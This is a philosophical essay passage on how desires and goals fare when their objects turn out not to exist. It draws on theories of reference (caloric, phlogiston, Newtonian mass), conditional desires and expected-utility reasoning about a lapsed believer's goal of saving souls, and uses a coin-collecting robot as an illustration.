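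Parfit answers in *The Unimportance of Identity* by restricting his argument to cases where the link between the facts is conceptual. If I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and you tell me that there is a copse on the hill, I learn what I can call the trees but nothing new about them. Similarly, Parfit thinks, if I knew all the facts about continuity and understood the concept of a person, I could work out whether some future person would be me. I could not work out the facts about a person in this way from the movements of particles, so the argument doesn't imply that only particles could matter. This also seems to deal with the case of the nerve fibres, because connecting them with pain would take a scientific discovery, not just an understanding of the word "pain".

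Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, reports that Johnston replied in his later book *Surviving Death* (2010) that we can't establish Reductionism just by thinking about our concepts. Parfit himself accepted that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against Reductionism. Hidalgo thinks Parfit has no adequate reply and defends a more radical Buddhist form of Reductionism instead.

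I am not sure the rejoinder succeeds. When Parfit first says that someone who knew the other facts could work out the facts about identity, he adds the condition that this person has no false beliefs about what persons are. So he can treat the non-existence of souls as a discovery about the world and still say that, once we have made it, only a conceptual step remains. Similarly, it is a fact about the world that no wood spirit holds a copse together, but someone who knows this and can see the trees has nothing more to discover about whether there is a copse.

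In *Experiences, subjects, and conceptual schemes*, Parfit withdrew his earlier claim that we could describe reality fully without saying that people exist. This concession helps Johnston, because if people belong in a full description, Johnston's ordinary fact that someone will be me is at least a fact about something real. Parfit would still deny that this fact is what matters.

### What would each side need to show?

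Even if the argument from below is sound, it shows only that identity is a poor reason for concern, not that anyone's concern depends on believing in a further fact. To show that, Parfit would have to show that people who really gave up the belief would anticipate their futures with less hope and dread. This is hard to test, because he can explain any concern that remains by saying that the belief remains too. He needs a sign of the belief other than the concern itself, and the Physical Spectrum might provide one. If someone felt no pull towards a yes-or-no answer in the middle cases, and still dreaded tomorrow's pain as much as anyone else, that would be evidence against Parfit.

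Johnston would need to show that there are, or could be, people like that. Pointing out that self-concern is natural isn't enough. A toddler dreads the needle long before she has any view about souls, so her dread can't have begun with a belief in souls. But by the time she is forty, she may believe she has a soul, and her dread of death may depend on that belief.

On justification, Johnston needs to explain what to do when it is unclear whether a future person will be me. Bělohrad gives the example of someone diagnosed with dementia who is deciding whether to sign an advance directive about her care. Telling her to care about the later patient because that patient will be her would not help, since informed people disagree about whether the patient will be her. Bělohrad thinks Johnston may be right about ordinary cases, but that we still need a metaphysical theory for cases like this one.

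Self-concern might also depend on our being agents rather than on any belief about souls, a possibility that neither of them emphasises. As Bělohrad explains, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that we must identify with our future selves because we have one body to act with and want to carry out plans that take time. Bělohrad objects that few people have plans that cover their whole lives. He cites research in which 14- and 15-year-olds valued $1,000 due in a year at only $343 now, while adults aged 26 to 30 valued it at $442.

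These figures also count slightly against the idea that our concern simply follows a belief in all-or-nothing identity, because presumably nearly all of these people believed they would still be themselves in a year. But they may just have been impatient or doubted that the money would arrive, and wanting money is very different from dreading pain.

Clare can't defend her goal the way Johnston defends self-concern. Even if there are no souls, there will still be somebody tomorrow whom I can truly call "me", and Johnston can say I cared about that person all along. But if there is no God, there is nothing Clare could truly call "God". To deny that her goal rests on a false supposition, she would have to argue that wanting to serve God never required believing in him.

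## Which objects of desire disappear when a theory is corrected, and which are only redescribed?

Chemists gave up caloric and phlogiston but kept heat. Philosophers call it elimination when people discover that a supposed thing does not exist, as with caloric, and reduction when they discover that a real thing is made of other things, as with heat.

Someone who valued warmth can go on valuing it under a better description, but nobody could ever have given a jar of phlogiston to someone who wanted one. People had badly mistaken theories of both heat and burning, so the size of their mistake doesn't explain why only heat survived. The usual explanation is that "heat" referred to the motion of particles all along, so scientists were learning more about something they had always been discussing, whereas "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

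### Two theories of reference

On the descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever fits enough of the beliefs that people attach to it. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates this with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. His listeners have never heard these names, so they have only his story to go on, in which X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. If the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z. If it isn't even nearly true of anyone, the names refer to nobody.

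Lewis thinks that scientists introduce new terms in the same way. We can write a theory as one long sentence, T[t], where t is the new term and people already understand all the other words. Replacing t with a variable gives a condition, T[x], and t refers to the one thing that meets it. If nothing comes close to meeting it, t refers to nothing. Lewis had already used phlogiston as his example of a term that refers to nothing in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970).

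Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed the causal theory of reference, which Stich summarizes in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). On this theory, someone first attaches a word to a thing or kind of thing they are in contact with, other people pick up the word from that person, and it keeps its reference however wrong their beliefs become. Suppose the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about a real man who never went near a great fish. On the causal theory, "Jonah" refers to that man, whereas on a simple descriptive theory it would refer to anyone who had survived three days inside a fish, even if the storytellers had never heard of him. Most people find the causal answer more natural here.

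On both theories, heat still exists, even though people were wrong to believe it was a fluid. They also believed that heat melts ice, makes iron expand, passes from hot things to cold ones and warms the skin. The motion of particles does all of this, and it is also what people were in contact with whenever they sat by a fire.

Caloric is a harder case. Lavoisier used the word for a fluid, so on the descriptive theory it probably refers to nothing. But the motion of particles melted the ice in his experiments, and on a generous version of the causal theory, "caloric" referred to that motion. Caloric would then exist, and Lavoisier would only have been wrong to think it was a fluid.

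Stich makes the same complaint about phlogiston. If a word can keep its reference through any amount of error, he finds it hard to see why we shouldn't call phlogiston real and identify it with oxygen. Oxygen is a poor candidate because burning things take it in, whereas chemists thought burning things gave off phlogiston. A causal theorist can also reply that nobody was ever in the right sort of contact with phlogiston, since chemists saw flames and guessed at a cause. But the theorist then has to explain which sort of contact counts.

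The theories can also disagree about witches. If a witch is someone with magical powers from the devil, nobody fits the description and there were never any witches. But villagers applied the word to real people they had contact with, so a crude causal theorist would have to conclude that witches existed and couldn't do magic. A more careful one can avoid that conclusion by saying that contact fixes the reference of a general word only when the samples share some underlying nature, as samples of water do and the people accused of witchcraft did not.

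Believers hold that a soul thinks and feels, makes each person who she is, is immaterial, and outlives the body. If there are no souls of this sort, the closest thing is an ordinary mind, which depends on a brain and dies with it. A descriptive theorist could say that a mind isn't close enough to count as a soul. A causal theorist could say that people who talked about souls were in daily contact with minds, so "soul" referred to minds, and souls exist after all.

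Identifying souls with minds would be little comfort to a believer who wants souls to reach heaven. If those minds end at death, no soul will get there. She wants a state of affairs, which can be impossible even if the souls in it are real.

### How close is close enough?

Lewis takes a position between the strictest version of the descriptive theory and the most generous version of the causal one. Suppose his detective made one small mistake, and Y went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. The story is then strictly true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. For Lewis, the names refer to the people who come nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough.

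More than twenty years later, Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, put this in terms of deserving a name. Perhaps nothing deserves a name perfectly, but something may deserve it well enough, and there is no sharp line where "well enough" begins. He supposes it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", the chemist Joseph Priestley's term for the gas we call oxygen, refers to oxygen or to nothing. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) is willing to give up some of our casual opinions about colour, but he doubts that a philosopher who claims that colours go away when the lights are off, or that material things never have them, is still talking about colours.

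On this view, whether a thing survives the correction of a theory is a matter of degree. An ordinary mind fits three of the five beliefs about the soul. The two it doesn't fit are that the soul is immaterial and that it outlives the body. If each belief has a weight of 0.2, the mind scores 0.6 out of 1, which might be enough to deserve the name "soul". If outliving the body has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1, the mind scores only 0.3, which might not be. Lewis offers no such formula, and these numbers are invented, but they show how the answer can depend on the weights even when the facts about minds stay the same.

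The features that decide whether something deserves an old name may not be the ones that matter to a goal described with that name. A historian of psychology might reasonably treat "soul" as an old word for the mind and regard the claim that it survives death as a mistake. But for someone who wants souls in heaven, surviving death is nearly the whole point. Conversely, being a fluid may be essential to anything that deserves the name "caloric", but a woman who wants caloric in her house only because she wants the house to be warm can get what she wants even if nothing deserves that name.

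Sometimes the vagueness makes no practical difference. If a patient wanted dephlogisticated air because it was easier to breathe, a flask of oxygen would give him what he wanted, whether or not "dephlogisticated air" referred to anything.

### When one word covers two things

Two things may also fit the old beliefs about equally well. In 1972 Lewis thought that the term would then refer to nothing. If the detective's story were true of two different trios, there would be no such person as *the* X. Later, in *Reduction of Mind*, he preferred to say, at least in some cases, that the term is ambiguous, an idea he credited to the philosopher Hartry Field.

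Field had set it out in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), and his example was Newton's word "mass". Newtonians believed that a body has the same mass at every speed, and also that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by the velocity does not give the momentum. Its relativistic mass does give the momentum, but it increases with speed v according to the formula

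m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field's view, there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant. Their word partially referred to both.

A Newtonian might have the final goal of increasing the mass of a 1 kg body. He could accelerate it to 0.6 of the speed of light. Its rest mass would still be 1 kg, but its relativistic mass would be 1/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.25 kg. Or he could leave the body at rest and bolt a 100-gram block to it.

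| | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Attach the block | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Accelerate the body to 0.6c | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |

If his goal was about rest mass, he should attach the block, and accelerating the body would waste fuel. If it was about relativistic mass, accelerating the body is the better choice. He can't settle the matter by recalling what he originally wanted, because he never distinguished the two. Physicists today usually mean rest mass by "mass", but that later convention can't show what he wanted.

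His goal still guides the choice between attaching the block and doing nothing, because attaching it is better on both readings. He lacks guidance only when the better option differs between the readings, which hardly ever happens in ordinary life. For example, a 1 kg body on an airliner flying at 250 metres per second gains less than a billionth of a gram of relativistic mass. Newtonians could therefore have pursued such a goal for centuries without finding out that it was ambiguous.

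Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought the break with Newton was sharper than this. *Meaning spaces* quotes his claim that the laws derived from Einstein's theory for low speeds are not really Newton's laws, and connects it with the idea that words like "mass" changed their reference. If Kuhn was right, the Newtonian wanted more of something that is neither rest mass nor relativistic mass. That is hard to reconcile with how well the Newtonian's goal works at low speeds, where either quantity would serve almost perfectly.

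### Not real and not fundamental

The new model of Dai's coin-collecting robot mentions only particles, but that doesn't mean coins have been eliminated. Physicists don't list coins among the basic things in the world either, and nobody concludes from this that we have no coins. Lewis gives the analogy of a grid of a million tiny spots, each light or dark, which together form a picture. A complete list of the spots needn't mention the picture, but the picture still exists, because the arrangement of the spots is all it takes for there to be one.

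A thing can be missing from a fundamental theory because it isn't real or only because it isn't fundamental. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the philosopher W. V. Quine saw no real difference, at least for mental states, between a physicalist (someone who believes that everything is physical) claiming to have eliminated them and claiming to have explained them.

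When applied to goals, Quine's doubt seems right about coins but wrong about souls. Suppose a philosopher persuades a coin collector that there are no coins, only particles in coin-like arrangements. The collector will start collecting the arrangements, and what he does will hardly change. A believer in souls can't make a similar adjustment, because no arrangement of particles distinguishes a saved soul from a lost one.

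This suggests a test that doesn't mention reference: whether a situation the person would once have counted as success still differs, in the corrected picture, from one they would have counted as failure. If the two no longer differ, the goal has lost its object. A coin in the jar still differs from a coin under the sofa in where certain particles are, and a warm room still differs from a cold one in how fast particles are moving.

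The test is better at showing that an object of desire has disappeared than at showing that it remains. A man who wants to drive the witches out of his village can tell whether the accused women are still there, whatever he believes about magic. Driving them out would change the village, but that change may have nothing to do with what he wanted.

### Can a theory of reference settle the matter?

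Stephen Stich once used the descriptive theory to argue that beliefs and desires do not exist. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he rejected that argument, along with every other attempt to use a theory of reference to settle what exists. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, reconstructs the dispute that changed Stich's mind. If our everyday understanding of the mind is badly mistaken, then on a descriptive theory "belief" refers to nothing, so there are no beliefs. William Lycan, who leaned towards the causal theory, expected "belief" to refer even then to some inner state we had been wrong about, so there would be beliefs. Two philosophers could therefore agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether beliefs exist, because they hold different theories of reference.

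Stich first hoped to find out which theory of reference matches people's ordinary thinking. He told people what Democritus had said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what scientists say now, and asked whether the earlier thinker and today's scientists were referring to the same things. After about a hundred responses, he had found so little agreement that he gave up. An abandoned pilot study isn't strong evidence, but the result is what one would expect if Lewis is right that "well enough" has no sharp boundary. Stich concluded that our ordinary ideas about reference probably don't determine what, if anything, the terms of badly mistaken theories refer to.

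He also asked why the answer would matter even if there were one. The chain that connects him with his daughter Rebecca's name is very different from the one that connects physicists with the word "quark", and he thinks that only our intuitions group them as reference. We could define a slightly different relation, which he calls REFERENCE*, on which "belief" picks out many things even if it refers to nothing. It is hard to see why the existence of beliefs should depend on which of these relations we happened to adopt.

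Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, add that these arguments are missing a step. To get from a claim about reference to a claim about existence, one needs the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Everyone accepts this principle, but a philosopher who identifies reference with a particular relation, such as a causal chain, has to show that the principle holds for that relation. Bishop and Stich know of nobody who has tried. Cohnitz replies that the arguments are valid as Stich reconstructs them, and that nobody seems to have made the bad ones.

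Even if Stich is right about existence, the only part of his objection that applies to goals is his point about indeterminacy. If we asked a woman who used to love caloric whether she would accept the motion of particles instead, she might be as unsure as the people in his survey, and there might be no fact about her that settles the answer.

His question about why we should care is less troubling here, because the person with the goal already cares about something. She can choose between candidates by what she wanted the thing for, without deciding which relation between words and things should be called reference. If she wanted caloric to feel it radiating through the house in January, the motion of particles is a good candidate, whatever "caloric" refers to.

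The missing step is harder to supply for goals. We would need a principle that someone who wants a thing wants whatever her word for it refers to, and this principle isn't obvious. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and "Jocasta" referred to his mother, so in one sense he wanted to marry his mother. But he didn't want to in the sense that explains his horror at learning the truth.

### Must people want whatever their words refer to?

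In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) described a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that our word "water" does not refer to that liquid. Suppose he is right, and that a thirsty astronaut lands there and asks for water. If the liquid quenches her thirst, she has what she wanted, even though her word refers only to H₂O. A chemist who had come to collect a sample of water would not get what he wanted from the lakes.

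A speaker's intention can also change what a word refers to. Bishop and Stich describe Philip Kitcher's view that Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things on different occasions. When Priestley meant air stripped of the substance that burning things were thought to give off, he referred to nothing, because there is no such substance. When he meant the gas that he and his mice had breathed in an experiment, he referred to oxygen.

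Kitcher's distinction is about speakers, but it can be extended to people who want things. Suppose two men ask Priestley for a jar of dephlogisticated air. One has tried the gas, liked it, and wants more. The other thinks phlogiston is filthy and wants air without any in it. If they learned modern chemistry, the first man would still want the gas. The second would learn that ordinary air had never contained phlogiston, and he would have no reason to want the jar.

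Some people do let others determine what they want. Kitcher allows for speakers who intend only to use a word as everyone else does. A child who wants her grandmother's soul to go to heaven may be such a speaker, meaning by "soul" whatever the vicar means. Because she has no more definite idea of her own, her wish is about whatever the vicar's word refers to, if it refers to anything.

For most adults, a better guide is to describe the thing as it really is, without the old word, and ask whether it is what they wanted. This can mislead, since someone may say yes only because the new description has given her a new desire, and it doesn't settle whether she *ought* to want the thing. But it gives a plausible answer about the man who wanted to drive out the witches. On the crude causal theory, "witches" referred to the women he accused, so if his goal had to follow the word, he would still have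 the same goal after learning that they had no magic. Surely he wanted them gone only *as witches*. If he keeps driving them out once he knows the truth, he must have some other reason.

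## If the object does not exist, is the goal frustrated, cancelled or merely inert?

Saying "She wants to sell her cello" normally implies that she believes she has one. Likewise, "She wants everyone's soul to reach heaven" implies that she believes everyone has a soul. Ordinary speech seems to link a desire to the belief that its object exists. If the desire itself depends on that belief, a person who gives up the belief can't keep the desire.

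A sentence's presupposition is what it takes for granted. "She sold her cello" presupposes that she had a cello. "She wants to sell her cello" presupposes that she believes she has one, so a speaker can say without contradiction that she wants to sell her cello but is wrong to think she has one. The linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed in 1974 that a report of someone's attitude is appropriate only if that person believes whatever the reported clause presupposes. In 1992 Irene Heim explained why this should hold for wanting. On her account, the report is true if, starting from each situation the woman thinks she may be in, she prefers the outcomes in which she sells the cello. This comparison makes sense only if she has a cello in all of those situations.

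Geurts (1998), in *Presuppositions and anaphors in attitude contexts*, defends a rival theory on which presuppositions work much like pronouns, by referring back to something already under discussion. On this theory, "her cello" can refer to a real cello that the speakers have mentioned or to one that exists only in her beliefs. The sentence's presupposition then depends partly on the earlier conversation, which is not part of her desire.

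Even if Heim is right, the dependence may lie only in the report. In his slides on *Conditional desires*, the linguist Kai von Fintel gives the example "Next semester, I want to teach Mondays and Wednesdays." On his analysis, this means that the best situations the speaker thinks possible are ones in which she teaches on those days. Suppose she would much prefer a term's leave, and then learns that she has got it. She will stop saying that she wants to teach on Mondays and Wednesdays because her beliefs have changed, but she will still rank leave first, then those two days, then any others.

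A believer who loses her faith could be in the same position. "She wants everyone's soul to reach heaven" is no longer right, and her friends might say instead that she *wishes* people had souls that could go there. That would be true if she cared as much as ever but knew it was hopeless. The old report would also be wrong if she had stopped caring altogether, so its being wrong doesn't tell us whether she still cares.

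Speakers can also avoid the presupposition by choosing other words. "She wants there to be souls in heaven" doesn't imply that she believes in souls. It makes their existence part of what she wants, whereas a sentence with the presupposition makes it something she takes for granted. If there are no souls, it matters which kind of sentence describes her better.

### Desires with a condition built in

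In *Desires* (*Mind*, 2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions. Its object, p, is what she wants to be the case, and its condition, q, has to hold for the desire to apply.

| | q is true | q is false |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | Satisfied | Cancelled |
| p is false | Frustrated | Cancelled |

An ordinary desire with no strings attached has a condition that is true whatever happens, so it can never be cancelled.

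Chappell (2008), in *Desires with Presuppositions*, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa has no Christmas at all, but it seems odd to say that the child's desire has been thwarted. McDaniel and Bradley compare such a desire to a bet that is off because its condition wasn't met, so nobody wins or loses. They also compare it to the sentence "The king of France is wise". P. F. Strawson thought that, since there is no king of France, the question of whether this sentence is true doesn't arise.

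For the believer, p is that souls reach heaven, and q might be that there are souls. If there are none, her desire is cancelled, and was even while she preached without doubt. A cancelled desire is therefore not the same as a dissolved one. Cancellation depends on the world, and a person can keep a cancelled desire all her life without finding out. The account doesn't settle whether she will lose the desire if she finds out.

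A conditional desire doesn't have to rest on a false supposition either. An agnostic might want souls, if there are any, to reach heaven. If there are none, her desire is cancelled, just as a believer's would be, but she never believed in them. The existence of souls is a condition in the content of her desire, so the desire doesn't depend on believing that they exist. The believer's mistake is her belief that the condition holds.

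The believer's desire may not have this condition, though. Chappell gives the example of wanting tea on condition that there is sugar. He thinks this is more plausibly an unconditional desire for tea *and* sugar, so a lack of sugar thwarts it. His test is whether going without the thing is in some sense bad from the person's point of view. Going without your sweet tea is bad in this sense, unlike going without an ice cream you no longer want.

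Believers could answer that test differently. One mainly fears that people will be damned. If she learns that there are no souls, she may be relieved that nobody was ever in danger, and her desire looks cancelled. Another wants her dead son to be happy in heaven. Learning that he has no soul would be close to the worst news she could get, and it would be strange to tell her that her desire had merely been cancelled. She wanted there to be a soul and wanted it to be happy, so her desire has been frustrated.

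### Objections to cancellation

It is easy to read too many conditions into desires. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, say for Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objected that the deaths would outweigh the desire rather than cancel it, since he would still want Bob to be happy and be sorry that Bob wasn't, but would want more to avoid the deaths. In a reply under Chappell's post, Bradley agreed that this was the better description of that case.

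In *Theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell reports a more general objection from Liz Harman. A boy wants to be a fireman when he grows up. Harman suggests that his desire does not include the condition "if I still want to then", though it is tempting to add it. He hasn't thought it through, and takes it for granted that he will still want to. Similarly, a believer may simply want souls to reach heaven, and never have asked herself what she would want if there were no souls. Her desire would then be unconditional, and the lack of souls would frustrate it.

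Chappell answers that the conditional account explains why a man who has lost interest in fire engines is no worse off for becoming an accountant, and asks what the alternative explains. This reply is fair in his case but less convincing for someone who gave up marriage and thirty years of her life to save souls. She may well think she is worse off if there were no souls to save, and if she does, the condition has nothing to explain in her case.

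Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, questions whether we need "cancelled" as a third status alongside "satisfied" and "frustrated". On the standard view, a desire that p is satisfied if p is true and frustrated otherwise. McDaniel and Bradley think this view goes wrong about Tom, who wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. They hold that eating didn't satisfy his earlier desire, and that going to bed instead wouldn't have frustrated it. They argue that Tom's desire was conditional on his still having it, so it was cancelled in both cases.

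Shaw replies that "satisfied" has several senses. In one, a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted is true. In another, it is satisfied when it ends in the normal way, as hunger does through eating but not through a pill that removes the appetite. Tom's desire wasn't satisfied in the second sense, because his hunger ended before dinner, but it was satisfied in the first, because he did eat. Shaw argues that once we separate these senses, the standard view no longer leads to a contradiction. He adds that the rival account gets complicated, because the desire that appears in Tom's satisfaction condition must have a satisfaction condition of its own.

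This seems right about Tom, but it doesn't carry over to Santa. The child still wants Santa to have a nice Christmas, so we can't explain our reluctance to call her desire frustrated by saying that the desire has ended. A defender of the standard view could say that the desire is frustrated, but that this matters so little that we hesitate to use the word. Shaw himself takes McDaniel and Bradley to mean only "not satisfied" by "frustrated", and in that sense the child's desire is frustrated. Everyone agrees that Santa won't have a nice Christmas and that no souls will reach heaven if there are none. The disagreement is over whether that counts as a failure by the person's own standards, and no general theory of desire can settle this for every believer.

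### A goal that ranks every possible world

Decision theorists usually describe what a person wants without mentioning conditions. *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)* (Elliott and Isserow 2021) sets out the standard framework, which combines a person's utility function with a credence function that assigns each proposition a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly she believes it. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by her credences.

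In their example, Alice cares overwhelmingly about how many puppies there are. U does not measure how she would feel, so a world full of puppies has high utility for her even if, in that world, she sadly believes puppies are extinct. Their preferred account of U is also Humean, meaning that a rational person's preferences have to be coherent but can otherwise be about anything.

A believer's U ranks worlds in which many souls reach heaven above worlds in which few do, and it can also rank worlds without souls. This ranking involves no assumption about which of these worlds is real. If she is wrong about souls, the error is entirely in C. This is close to Hume's claim that the judgment, not the passion, is unreasonable, but the framework doesn't give that claim much independent support, because it separates beliefs from preferences at the start.

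Suppose the believer can spend her life preaching or nursing. If there are souls, preaching will save 100 of them, and nursing will save 10, because a few patients repent on their deathbeds. She cares only about the number of souls saved, and a world without souls scores zero. If c is her credence that there are souls, the expected utilities are

preaching: 100c
nursing: 10c

Whenever c is above zero, preaching has ten times the expected utility of nursing, even if she thinks the odds are a million to one against souls. She has no other goal to weigh against it, so she prefers preaching. At c = 0 both options have zero expected utility, and she is indifferent.

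Most people care about more than one thing, so suppose she also wants to relieve pain. Only nursing does this, and the relief is worth 5 units to her whether or not souls exist. Preaching is then the better choice only if 100c > 10c + 5, which means c must be above 1/18, or about 0.056.

| Credence in souls | Preaching | Nursing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 | Preaching |
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | Preaching |
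| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | Preaching |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.1 | Nursing |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Nursing |

As her faith fades, she leaves preaching to work in a hospital, but what she wants does not change. She values a soul in heaven as much in the last row as in the first. An observer who saw her change careers might wrongly conclude that she had stopped caring about souls.

At a credence of 0.01, her goal is outweighed in this choice, but it isn't inert. If a new way of preaching would save 10,000 souls, its expected utility would be 100, and she would go back to preaching. The goal is strictly inert only when it adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, so that removing it would change none of her choices.

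A goal can meet that definition even if its object exists. Suppose a believer is certain that God will bring every soul to heaven whatever anyone does. She wants that outcome, but wanting it gives her no reason to preach or do anything else. Her goal is as inert as that of someone who is certain there are no souls, yet she may be right about what exists. Inertness is therefore not a sign that a goal rests on a false supposition.

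### How much doubt does it take?

A goal loses its influence more slowly when the stakes are higher. A believer who thinks heaven lasts for ever may value each soul at a million units. Preaching then beats nursing unless her credence is below about 0.00000006, which is lower than most atheists would claim.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this kind of swamping, in which an unlikely hypothesis dominates a calculation because so much depends on it. Their example is the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have swamped every other consideration, but it would have been absurd to conclude that burning the atmosphere wouldn't be so bad. By the same reasoning, the believer shouldn't lower the value of a soul just because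 it makes preaching win too often. MacAskill and his colleagues do worry that maximising an expectation might require actions with almost no chance of doing any good, and they regard this as a problem for decision theory in general.

Strict inertness requires a credence of exactly zero, which is extreme. Under Elliott and Isserow's conditions, an inconsistent proposition gets zero. If the idea of an immaterial soul is incoherent, as some philosophers think, then zero is correct. If souls could have existed but don't, an ordinary sceptic who is honest about her fallibility will probably keep a little credence in them, so her goal will usually be outweighed but not inert.

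The difference matters if new evidence turns up. Suppose her credence is 0.001, and she then sees something that is a thousand times likelier if there are souls than if there are none. By Bayes' rule, her credence rises to about one half. Preaching now scores 50 against nursing's 10, so she returns to it without any change in her utility function. If her credence had been exactly zero, it would have stayed there, since a thousand times zero is zero. So if we say that a person with an inert goal would take it up again if the object turned out to exist, we have to assume that she loses her certainty in some other way.

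The calculation holds U fixed, so it shows only that someone could lose her belief and keep her goal, not that people generally do. If her concern for souls depends on her belief in them, as Hume's account suggests, then U changes as c falls and the numbers in the table no longer apply to her.

It may also be too easy to have a goal in this sense. Almost all kind people who have never believed in souls would agree that, if there were souls, it would be better for them to be happy than to burn. Their utility functions would rank those worlds just as the lapsed believer's does. They would also have inert goals about the welfare of unicorns, and of everything else that might have existed and could suffer. Having such goals seems very different from having once devoted one's life to saving souls.

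Chappell noted that if you are stuck with a craving for chocolate, you would rather eat some than not, but this doesn't show that you want chocolate now, even conditionally. When he asked what more a desire needs, Bradley answered that it needs something "warmer" than a preference, with a pull like an urge. A lapsed believer who still grieves for unsaved souls may have kept some of that warmth, but the lifelong atheist has only the preference. Utility functions represent preferences, so they don't distinguish between the two women. The label "inert goal" fits the lapsed believer better than the atheist.

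### Would she want to find out?

In this framework, a goal gives its owner a reason to find out whether its object exists, even though the answer could leave her with nothing to pursue. This holds at least if she can find out without giving anything up.

Elliott and Isserow imagine a perfectly reliable oracle who offers to answer a question for free. Suppose the believer's credence that there are souls is 0.5, and the oracle offers to tell her whether there are any. If she declines, she will preach, with an expected utility of 50. If she accepts, there is a 50% chance she will hear that there are souls and preach, with a utility of 100, and a 50% chance she will hear that there are none and nurse, with a utility of 5. Accepting therefore has an expected utility of 52.5, so she should ask. Her desire to save souls gives her no reason to refuse, because if she learns that there are no souls,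 she hasn't failed to save any.

Elliott and Isserow point out that learning usually has drawbacks. They argue that an ordinary person who cares about being good would probably be irrational to accept even a free offer to learn whether there are any moral facts, because of what the answer might do to her. The believer may be in a similar position. If she would lose her friends and her peace of mind on hearing that there are no souls, and she values these at more than 5 units, she does better not to ask, though for the sake of her own comfort rather than out of concern for souls.

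### Does a world without souls score zero?

In all these figures, a world without souls scores zero. That may look like a large assumption, since believers seemed to disagree on this very point. A mother who would be devastated to learn that her son has no soul might score it very low, and a woman who had feared for the damned might score it quite high.

Let k be the score of a world without souls, leaving aside the relief of pain. The expected utilities become

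preaching: 100c + k(1 − c)
nursing: 10c + k(1 − c)

Because k adds the same amount to preaching and nursing, preaching still leads by 90c, or by 90c − 5 with the relief of pain included. The mother and the woman who feared damnation should therefore make the same choice if they agree about everything else. Whether the lack of souls frustrates a desire or cancels it is roughly a matter of how high k is, so it makes no difference to what either of them should do here.

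This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that nothing she does affects whether souls exist. If she could create souls, she would need to know whether a world with some saved and some damned was better than a world with no souls, so k would matter a great deal. The value of k also affects how she should take the news. The second assumption is that all worlds without souls score the same. If she starts to prefer some of these worlds because of how the living fare there, she either already had another goal or has begun to redirect this one.

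For some goals, moreover, there may be no value of k. It depends on exactly what she wants.

| What she wants | A world without souls |
|---|---|
| As many souls in heaven as possible | Scores 0 |
| No soul to be lost | Gives her everything she wants |
| As large a share of souls in heaven as possible | Has no score, since the share is 0/0 |

If souls do not exist, the goal that no soul be lost was never frustrated or cancelled, because it was satisfied all along. This result is odd but correct. If there are no souls, none is lost, just as a shepherd with no sheep has lost none.

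If a world without souls has no score, as in the last row, then any option that might be taken in such a world has no expected utility, because one of the terms in its average is missing. A believer who is 99 per cent sure that there are souls could not say that preaching is better than nursing. Nor could she use her wish to relieve pain to choose between them, because adding 5 to an undefined quantity leaves it undefined. An undefined goal would therefore prevent her from choosing by her other goals, which an inert goal would still let her do.

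Similar problems arise elsewhere in decision theory. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that if the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, views that rely on expected value alone imply that none of our options is better than any other. That problem has a different cause, namely how probabilities are spread over possible futures, but the result is the same. MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, argues that even some credence in nihilism, the view that nothing matters, can have this effect on expected-value reasoning, as can other kinds of incomparability.

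MacAskill was replying to Jacob Ross, who had argued that a rational person may assume for practical purposes that nihilism is false. The believer could likewise reason as if souls certainly existed. But preaching would then score 100 to nursing's 15 even if she thought the odds were a million to one against souls, and she would be ignoring pain that she could almost certainly relieve. Ignoring nihilism loses nothing if nihilism is true, but the patients still suffer if there are no souls.

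A better solution is for her to fill the gap with zero for convenience. She doesn't need to know which number is right, because it makes no difference to the comparison between preaching and nursing. This fits the comparison with a bet, since a gambler whose bet is off has neither won nor lost but still has a definite amount of money in his wallet. It also fits how people behave, since believers with a few doubts can usually still compare one way of life with another.

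Filling the gap in the utility function with a single number is legitimate only because preaching and nursing do equally little for souls in a world that has none. The same repair doesn't work for Dai's coin-collecting robot, whose utility function has no score for any world in its new model. If a programmer stopped the crash by giving every world a score of zero, the robot would be indifferent between finding a coin and leaving it under the sofa. Its goal would be inert even though the coins still existed.

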